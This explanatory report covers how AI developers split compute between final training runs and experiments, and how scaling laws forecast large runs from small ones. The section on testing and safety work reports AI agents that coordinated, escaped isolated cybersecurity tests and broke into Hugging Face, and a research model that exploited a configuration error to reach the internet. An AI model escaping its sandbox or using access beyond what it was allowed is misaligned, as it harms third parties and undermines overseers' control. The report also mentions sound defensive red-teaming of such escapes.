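OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that paid for the final runs of models it released. Epoch AI based its estimate of the total on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. In those reports, training compute was $3 billion and research compute was $1 billion, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. The documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

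To estimate the cost of final runs, Epoch counted models released up to March 2025, because models come out some time after they are trained. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $370 million, which is most of the total for final runs.

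Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs. They used the run-time formula to convert each model's training compute into chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price. Much of the resulting estimate is uncertain. For example, Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models would lower the final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending from 22.6% to about 12%, but that understates the true share because total spending still includes research on those models.

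Two non-commercial projects have published records of their chip use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the figures for the Olmo 3 models. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the development of Moshi, a speech model from the research laboratory Kyutai, using logs of 3,534 training runs over nine months.

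| Developer or model | Total | Share used by final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% |
| Moshi | Nine months of work | Under 4% |

A final run's share of operations can be larger than its share of spending. Denain and Wu point out that chips tend to do less useful work per hour in experiments than in a final run, because they sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail. If experiments did half as many operations per dollar as the final run, a final run with 10% of the spending would do 18% of the operations.

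The Olmo 3 and Moshi records also show how compute outside the final runs was used. Development of Olmo 3 used 6.85 million chip-hours, enough to occupy 1,024 chips for about nine months. Development accounted for 68.5% of the compute for pretraining but more than 91% for every stage of post-training, where the final runs are small and the developers tried many variants. Morrison and colleagues had found that development took only about 50% of the compute for earlier models with simpler post-training. They attribute the rise to the extra stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

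For Moshi, design and tuning took 71% of the compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and safety analyses and tests of individual design choices 11%. The whole development of Moshi's fairly standard language model used about 6.5 times as much compute as its final run, while the ratio for the more novel main speech model was about 40. If AI researchers pursue unfamiliar designs, experiments may therefore take an even larger share of compute than they do today.

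A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the split of R&D spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models as one of the biggest unknowns in forecasting AI progress.

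### Sharing a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a developer's final runs use 10% of a year's chip time and its stock of chips stays the same. If the work were perfectly parallel, the whole stock could complete those runs in about 36 days, but every experiment would stop meanwhile. Using only some of the chips takes longer:

run time = 365 days × 10% / share of chips used

| Share of chips used for the final run | Run time | Share left for experiments during the run |
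|---|---|---|
| 10% | 365 days | 90% |
| 25% | 146 days | 75% |
| 40% | 91 days | 60% |
| 100% | 36.5 days | None |

Experiments use 90% of the year's chip time in every row, so concentrating the chips doesn't reduce total research compute. It produces the new model months earlier but leaves a period with few or no experimental results.

More frequent generations leave less compute for experiments. If the 10% covers one generation, four generations a year take 40% of the chip time. The remaining 60% gives each generation's experiments 15% of a year's chip time, a sixth of their share with one generation a year. Ten generations a year would leave nothing for experiments. Better algorithms ease this limit only if the developer uses them to reduce the compute each run uses.

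In practice, stocks of chips grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A run that takes 36 days on one year's chips would take nine days with four times the computing power. But the compute used for frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year, so final runs needn't become a smaller share of total compute.

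OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to run models for customers rather than for R&D. A developer with the same split could halve the run times in the table by diverting those chips as well, but it would have to stop serving its users.

### Making data and practice tasks

Developers also have to produce much of a model's training data. The Olmo 3 developers used 4.9 million chip-hours on an older type of chip to generate training examples and discard problems that were too easy for the model. The 8.34 million chip-hours in the table do not include this work.

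Some of the data takes people time to produce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites OpenAI reportedly paying former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Other companies turn real software into reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises by trying to reproduce what human programmers built. A developer can prepare such material alongside other work, but it must be ready before the final run can use it.

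Forethought expects this to become harder once AI surpasses human experts, because there will be no better human work to copy. AI systems would have to produce better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer. That would replace some of the human time with compute from the same stock of chips. Human-written material would also be missing for new methods that AI systems invent. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from a vast number of human-written explanations and programs. If an AI system invents a replacement, the developer may need to generate a large body of material to teach it to the next model.

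Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop progress from accelerating. Suppose successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they last 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still half as long as the one before.

This depends on the delay shrinking along with the steps. If producing new data added a fixed three months to each step, the steps would last 15, 9 and 6 months, and no later step could take less than three months. Forethought argues that the handicap is about the same at every stage, but this is a judgement about future research. It also notes that data in many areas is already close to the level of human experts. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

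### Testing and safety work

Testing starts during training. About 7% of Moshi's compute, excluding work on its language model, went to evaluating models partway through their training runs, and about a quarter of that produced samples for people to judge. Chips can generate these samples quickly, but people need time to listen to them.

Safety problems can hold up a developer for longer, as happened several times at OpenAI in 2026. In July, about 1,200 of its AI agents were working on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated with one another, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.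 It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and restarted the large run on 28 August.

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed the release of a new model, Astra, because it could carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models for that reason. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

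Another pause followed in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training of OpenAI's most capable models resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

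These cases show that a developer with plenty of chips may still have to wait for safety work. They were responses to unusual incidents, so they don't show how long that work normally takes. AI can do some of the work, as OpenAI's agents did, but people may want to check the results independently. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By the time they reported these on 22 October, OpenAI had told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

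Such delays matter more as the rest of the cycle gets faster. A two-week pause adds 16% to a 90-day run but 44% to a 32-day run.

### Releases and generations

New models come out more often than this long process might suggest, but the intervals between releases are a poor measure of generation time. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026, at intervals of about six and thirteen months.

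A new release may not involve a larger training run. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Several releases can also come from one pretrained model. In its estimate for 2024, Epoch presumed that o1, o3 and their smaller versions all started from GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, with further training that used 1% to 30% as much compute as the original training.

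Release dates can also lag well behind training. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5's training run probably lasted from May to September 2024, and the model came out about five months later. A developer can use a model for its own research before selling it, so a delayed release doesn't necessarily delay the feedback loop. A pause in training does delay it, unless the developer can make up the time elsewhere.

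Changes of leader are even less informative. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that GPT-4 had held the top position on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, longer than any other model. How long a model leads depends on its competitors as well as its own developer. If five companies each took a year to produce a generation and released their models at even intervals, a new leader could appear about every two and a half months.

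### How much research can run in parallel

Full automation could give a developer millions of AI researchers to work between training runs. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that doubling the number of researchers can't always speed up progress by the same proportion, although most models of an intelligence explosion assume it does. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one would. Some work also can't be rushed. In his example, however many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

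Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research a developer can usefully do at once:

effective research = the smaller of (available research effort, effort that can work in parallel)

The second quantity depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results, such as software that organises teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual predictions of an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

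One limit comes from experiments that depend on earlier results. Suppose a developer needs ten rounds of experiments to settle a training recipe, and each round takes five days. More chips allow more experiments in each round, but the ten rounds still take 50 days. Researchers with better judgement might need only five rounds, which would halve the time. Trammell accepts that AI could speed up research in this way, since his limit mainly concerns the gain from adding researchers.

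The other limit is coordination. Copies of an AI model can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately, so Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But today's copies tend to share blind spots. Developers might eventually train them to think more differently from one another than people do.

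Nobody has measured how much these limits would slow AI research. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than they have, so historical data are little help in predicting what happens when researchers are abundant. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same fixed time to work on the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The results would show when extra agents start duplicating work, and how much it helps to give them better coordination tools. The test would reveal less about the delays from long experiments, because NanoGPT trains quickly. Those delays depend on how small a trial model can be while still giving results that apply to the large one.

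## Predicting a large run from small ones

Because developers test most ideas on small models, they need a way to predict how a large one would perform.

### Fitting a curve to small runs

The usual measure of progress in pretraining is loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Loss tends to fall smoothly as training compute grows, and a simple formula describes the pattern:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*ᵃ

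*L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, *A*/*C*ᵃ, is the reducible loss, where *A* sets its size and *a* sets how fast it falls as compute grows. Researchers call a fitted formula like this a scaling law.

To use it, a developer trains a ladder of small models with the same recipe, each with several times as much compute as the one before. The developer fits *E*, *A* and *a* to the models' final losses, then extends the curve to the size of the planned run. To compare two methods, the developer trains a ladder for each, compares the two curves at the planned size, and does a large run with only the better method.

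Developers can compare datasets in the same way. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes a two-step version in which one curve predicts loss from compute and a second, S-shaped curve predicts test accuracy from loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains three models with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, and their losses are 2.95, 2.70 and 2.50. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.25 and the second by 0.20, which is 0.8 times as much. If this pattern continues, the next reductions will be 0.16, 0.128 and so on, adding up to 0.80. The irreducible loss is therefore 1.70, and the reducible loss at 10²⁰ FLOP is 0.80. At 10²⁵ FLOP, after five more tenfold increases, the reducible loss will be

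0.80 × 0.8⁵ = 0.26

Now suppose the reducible loss really falls to 0.82 of its value with each tenfold increase, and the other estimates are correct. At 10²⁵ FLOP it will be 0.30. The fitted curve predicted that result for a run with only 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the error is equivalent to misjudging compute 3.6-fold. It is much smaller closer to the ladder:

| Compute (FLOP) | Predicted reducible loss | Actual reducible loss | Equivalent error in compute |
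|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.3-fold |
| 10²² | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.7-fold |
| 10²³ | 0.41 | 0.44 | 2.1-fold |
| 10²⁵ | 0.26 | 0.30 | 3.6-fold |

Having to estimate the irreducible loss adds to the uncertainty. If the middle model's loss had been 2.705 instead of 2.70, the same calculation would have given an irreducible loss of 1.45 and a total loss of 1.88 instead of 1.96 at 10²⁵ FLOP. An error of 0.005 in one small run would have become an error of 0.08 in the forecast. For this reason, real ladders have more than three models. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also describes two checks on the fit, which are repeating runs from different random starts and predicting trial runs left out of the fit.

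Leaving out the irreducible loss makes predictions less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) predicts the results of models with up to 12 billion weights from those of smaller ones. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the average prediction error was 22% without a term for irreducible loss and 6% with one. On a second set of models, trained on data without duplicates, the term reduced the error from 22% to 10%.

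Precision matters just as much for comparing methods. Suppose a new method has a reducible loss of 0.82 at 10²⁰ FLOP, slightly worse than the old method's 0.80, but each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that loss by 0.78 instead of 0.80. The new method overtakes the old one at about 10²¹ FLOP, and by 10²⁵ FLOP the old method would need 2.9 times as much compute to match it. A developer that compared the methods only at 10²⁰ FLOP would reject the better one. But the difference between the factors 0.78 and 0.80 is the same size as the fitting error in the table, so a developer using a ladder with that much error might not detect it. Using the same data for both ladders helps, because some errors then affect both curves equally.

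### What the early scaling laws got wrong

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss of language models falls predictably as compute increases over many orders of magnitude. Based on their fits, they recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much data.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in 2022, in work that became known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. They split the reducible loss into two parts, one for a model with too few weights (*N*) and one for too little data (*D*):

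*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Since compute is about 6*ND*, a larger model leaves less compute for data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times as much compute calls for a model about 3.2 times as large and 3.2 times as much data. By this standard, developers who followed the earlier advice had trained models that were too large on too little data.

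*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that traced the conflict to how the two groups counted weights, how long they took to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether they adjusted settings for each model size. These choices have the largest effect on small models, which are the ones a ladder starts with.

Later researchers also corrected the Chinchilla analysis. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published charts and found that one of the three fits had stopped too early. Confidence intervals as narrow as the ones it gave would have required more than 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. The main recommendation still held. In 2026, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector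 Figures* again found that the best model size grows with roughly the square root of compute, but put the width of the confidence interval for that exponent at about 0.045 instead of 0.001. When extrapolating to 100,000 times more compute, the top of the wider interval gives a model size about 1.7 times as large as the bottom does.

The formula may also need changing. *Skaling* (2026) reports that Chinchilla's version fits models within the tested range very well but makes larger errors outside it. On one set of models, its average error for the most distant predictions was 5%, rising to 15% when the fit used only about a tenth as much compute. A formula in which model size and data interact did better in both cases. A good fit to the ladder is therefore weak evidence that the forecast will be right.

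### How far forecasts have reached

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made this kind of forecasting widely known. OpenAI had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a thousandth of its compute. But it didn't publish the model's size or details of its training data, so outsiders couldn't repeat the forecast.

marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one model in the open Delphi collection, reports a more recent forecast that is easier to check because the developers registered it in advance. They predicted the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the run's compute. On the curve in the worked example, a 0.2% error in loss would be equivalent to misjudging compute by about 11%.

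If every ladder used this little compute, a developer could test a hundred methods with a third of the compute of one large run. Trials can also run in parallel, so the total time depends mainly on the longest one. Chan and colleagues cite extrapolation from very small models as a reason why compute for experiments might not hold back an intelligence explosion, and they think further research could plausibly improve such extrapolation.

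However, a forecast that reaches 300 times beyond its ladder doesn't show whether experiments must grow along with frontier runs. They would have to grow if forecasts could reach no further than that. A run the size of Grok 3 would already need a ladder of about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the whole pretraining of Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model. Experiments could stay the same size only if forecasts reached further each year.

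To find out how small the first models in a ladder can be, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. The results depended mainly on tuning the hyperparameters, the settings that the developer chooses before training. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

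| Combinations of settings tried at each size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | None visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Visible, but poor at extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models need a long search because few combinations of settings work well for them. The share that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million weights to 28.1% for those with 134 million. The smallest models train in less than an hour on one chip, so 256 attempts still take little compute.

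Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss magnifies small errors, even with good tuning. They recommend using small models to understand how a design behaves as it grows, as well as to predict its loss. In their example, they used small models to correctly identify the better of two places to put normalisation, an operation that keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Researchers had taken years to settle that question using larger models. Their method applies to changes in the model, and they expect changes in the data to need different techniques.

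### Carrying settings over to a large model

A developer can't try 256 combinations of settings on a frontier model. With hyperparameter transfer, the developer finds the best settings for a small model and calculates the corresponding ones for the large model. Copying the learning rate unchanged usually fails, because the best value falls as the layers get wider.

Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs. The weights start random, so many of the terms cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The changes that training makes to the weights tend to reinforce one another, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If a layer becomes eight times as wide, the same learning rate can change its outputs about eight times as much at each step.

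Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, corrects for both effects. In a common version, the developer divides the internal layers' learning rate by the factor by which the width grows, and divides their initial weights by the square root of that factor. For a model eight times as wide, the learning rate falls to an eighth and the initial weights to about 35% of their former size. The outputs then change by similar amounts at any width, so a setting that works for the small model should also work for the large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for this.

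The original researchers tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the results to train one with 6.7 billion. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the search used 7% as much compute as the large model's pretraining. The same review lists learning rates and the size of the initial weights among the settings that carry over to larger models. The best batch size and length of training may not, which is a problem because larger models usually train on more data.

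Researchers have since extended the method to longer runs. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best learning rate carried over to wider models but fell as runs got longer. It uses this correction:

new learning rate = old learning rate × (old run length / new run length)^(1/3)

A run ten times as long therefore needs slightly less than half the learning rate. Delphi uses almost the same rule, with an exponent of 0.3. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) adds rules for deeper models and different batch sizes.

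Transferring settings from small models to large ones still has problems. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that muP helps mostly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings from a small image-recognition model worked well on three larger models of similar depth, but muP gave poor results on a much deeper one, apparently because the learning rate was too high for the extra layers. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) does not transfer batch size and instead sets it based on the hardware, partly because researchers disagree about how the critical batch size grows.

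These failures affect forecasts as well as the final model. A ladder of small runs measures how performance changes with scale when every model has good settings. If the large model's settings are worse, it will fall short of the curve even if the curve was right.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning took longer than pretraining on Beam, so forecasts of pretraining cover only part of the training time. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours to test whether reinforcement learning is also predictable. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured how often their attempts at unseen problems were correct (the pass rate).

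A pass rate can't rise above 100%, and it often levels off well below that. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*P* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᵇ)

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start and *P* is the ceiling it approaches. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *b* sets how steep the curve is.

For a model with 8 billion weights, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and predicted the next 50,000. The predicted ceiling was 0.645, and the actual run levelled off near 0.65. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 chip-hours and predicted results up to 45,000, and the predictions again closely matched the run. The ceilings from three repeated runs were within 0.015 of their centre. An ordinary power law did much worse, predicting that the 8-billion-weight model would eventually solve every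 problem.

Khatri and colleagues also used the curves to choose between methods. Larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first but led to higher ceilings, so choosing by the final score of a short trial would have meant picking the wrong option. The researchers first compared methods in trials of about 4,000 chip-hours, which take two days on 80 chips. They then ran the best combination and its variants for 16,000 chip-hours each and used the first half of each run to predict the second.

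These forecasts extrapolate much less far than those in pretraining. They extend a run by a factor of two or three on the same model, rather than predicting a large model from a small one. On 80 chips, a run of 100,000 chip-hours takes 52 days, and the developer has to wait 26 days for the data needed to forecast the rest. The forecast can let the developer stop a bad run halfway, but a good run still takes the full 52 days.

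Forecasts have extrapolated further for some other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) trains models on examples of software tool use and predicts results at up to 16 times the compute of the runs used to fit its formula. The average error in the score was 0.03 when the formula accounted for the mix of training examples, and 0.17 when it counted only their quantity. The simpler formula could therefore badly mislead a developer that changes the mix between the small runs and the large one.

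### AI systems as forecasters

If AI systems take over research, they will also have to decide which small runs are worth paying for. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 30 problems using records of past experiments. In one version, the agent received all the small-scale results and had to find a formula that predicted larger runs. In the other, it saw a list of experiments with prices and had to choose which results to buy.

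When the eight agents had all the data, their median scores were all between 0.72 and 0.75. A score of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than guessing the average result. When the agents had to choose which experiments to buy, the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and almost a third of attempts scored zero or below or produced no valid forecast. Agents that bought everything did as well as before, so poor choices of experiments caused the drop.

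The AI models tended to buy results from cheap runs. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro bought detailed results for four inexpensive groups of models and only two early results for each of 14 others. It assumed that all the groups improved at the same rate, then extrapolated up to 1,000 times beyond its data. The forecast was far worse than guessing the average. A few larger runs could have tested the assumption. Spending more did not guarantee success. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median score while typically spending 4% of the cost of the full set, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol spent 35% and scored slightly lower.

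These results probably understate what agents can do on ordinary scaling laws, because Meng and colleagues kept only problems that a standard formula handled poorly. The agents also couldn't design their own experiments.

AI systems can also save compute by predicting early in a training run how it will end. In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 saw the first 20% of a very small model's training run and a description of its set-up. Its forecasts of the later losses were off by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.58 when it saw only the loss curve. For a 90-day run, a forecast at the same point would come after 18 days.

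The largest saving would come from rejecting bad ideas without running them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave AI systems descriptions of two research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than chance, even when given related papers. Chan and colleagues nevertheless cite the work as evidence that AI systems can sometimes beat human experts at this task, which suggests that specialised training matters. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports that explanation, since it found that small models trained on past results matched or beat frontier models. However, it covered only language-processing research and didn't measure how much the forecasts would help in choosing new projects.

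*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) tested such predictions inside a working research agent. The agent could propose many more solutions than it could run, so a language model chose among them after reading the plans, the code and earlier results. This raised the average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. When the language model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729. Reading alone accounted for about three fifths of the total improvement.

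## Where small experiments fail to predict large models

Researchers can accurately forecast one recipe's loss and still not know which of two recipes is better, or what the finished model will be able to do. If predictions from small runs are often wrong on these points, automated researchers will need large experiments, and a fixed stock of chips will limit how many they can run.

### Choosing training data from small runs

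In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how often small training runs can be used to identify the better training data for larger models. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 datasets, with three random starts. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave smaller models the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests also did so for the largest models.

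Experiments on models with 150 million weights identified the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the six-operations rule, each of these runs used about 2% as much compute as a run at the largest size. Many of the wrong choices probably matter little, because they involve datasets of similar quality. For some datasets, the standard deviation of scores between repeated runs of the largest model was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests.

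Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes. None was better for choosing between datasets than ranking them at one size with the same compute. In principle, scaling laws should do better because they can show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. The curves often crossed, but noise made it hard to tell which crossings were real. The success of the simple ranking suggests that few crossings changed the winner over this range of model sizes.

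Some abilities are much easier to predict than others. For ARC Easy, a test of school science, runs with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute gave useful predictions. For BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained versions of the largest models predicted better than chance. Measuring the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, raised prediction accuracy on two coding tests from near chance to about 80%, but it didn't help on two mathematics tests.

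The largest of these runs used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Grok 3 used 500,000 times as much. The results therefore cover only the lower part of the compute range over which a frontier developer has to extrapolate.

### When loss doesn't predict ability

Developers often predict a large model's loss first, then use the loss to predict its test scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined the second step using results from an earlier study of 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the other 28 got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

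The text used to measure loss can also change which training dataset looks better. Researchers need to measure each model's loss on the same text, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when the common text came from C4. The order reversed when the common text was computer code.

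Results on the same task can differ between projects. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean trend in Magnusson and colleagues' models. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho note that their evidence concerns current practice and that better methods might make forecasts more reliable.

Lourie and colleagues offer a partial answer in their 2026 study of small models. They rely on other researchers' finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their designs differ. Developers could then use loss to choose the better of two designs, even if they couldn't predict any test score. Lourie and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate gradually during training made small runs much better at predicting loss, cutting the scaling law's squared prediction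 error by 98%.

This answer doesn't help with choosing data. Developers can use it to predict only which design will produce a more able model, not whether that model will be much better at research, which the feedback loop depends on.

### Methods that gain more at scale

A small experiment can also correctly show which method is better but give a badly wrong estimate of how much it will help a large model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measures this using compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4. The paper lets the gain vary with compute, whereas earlier work usually treated it as a single number for each method.

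Researchers first changed individual parts of a small transformer, such as its normalisation and its optimiser. Most of these changes gave less than a 2-fold gain. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to transformers from an older network called an LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so combining results this way can greatly overstate progress.

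They then trained modern transformers, transformers with older parts, and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights. As compute grew, the two kinds of transformer improved at nearly the same rate, so the newer parts are worth about the same factor at any scale. LSTMs improved more slowly, so the advantage of transformers kept growing:

| Point of comparison | Gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers |
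|---|---|
| A high loss, which very small models can reach | 7.9 |
| A lower loss | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 (extrapolated) | About 77 |
| Compute typical of 2023 (extrapolated) | 352, for an early transformer recipe |

The other method that gained with scale was Chinchilla's balance between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect instead of measuring it, and assumed that developers had previously followed Kaplan's advice. In the range that Kaplan's group tested, the two approaches are about equally efficient, so the flaw in Kaplan's advice was almost invisible in small runs. The gap widens in larger runs, and by 2023 Chinchilla's balance was 3.7 times as efficient.

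Including a factor of 2.6 for all the other improvements, the total gain by 2023 is about 3,360-fold. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over about the same decade was perhaps 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues summarise these findings as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. The current version of the paper gives about 2.1 times a year at the frontier. At small scale, a 20-fold gain in ten years is about 1.35 times a year.

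These results conflict with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 and found that changes in how steeply performance improves with scale contributed almost nothing. That estimate came from fitting formulas to past models, and compute and algorithms improved together over those years, so their effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled experiments avoid this problem, but they depend on extrapolating from tiny models to runs of about 10²² FLOP. The LSTMs may also have needed a long search for good settings, as small transformers do. A slightly steeper curve for LSTMs would greatly reduce the 352-fold gain.

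If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute. If a developer used the same transformer recipe every year but trained with increasing compute, its efficiency relative to LSTMs would appear to grow by about 63% a year. This source of progress would mostly disappear if the stock of chips stopped growing. For this reason, Chan and colleagues warn that historical data probably overstate how much progress additional research would bring without more compute.

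Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A developer that tested only small models would discard such methods. The transformer already beat the LSTM at the smallest scales the researchers compared, so it was not one of these methods.

### Can more researchers make up for limited compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this concern into an economic model. The rate at which algorithms improve is

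d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the compute available for research, and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. The function *F* combines compute and labour into a single amount of research effort. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas, λ accounts for researchers hindering one another, and *θ* is a constant.

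The result depends mainly on how easily labour can replace compute in *F*. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and researchers without enough compute soon run out of useful things to do.

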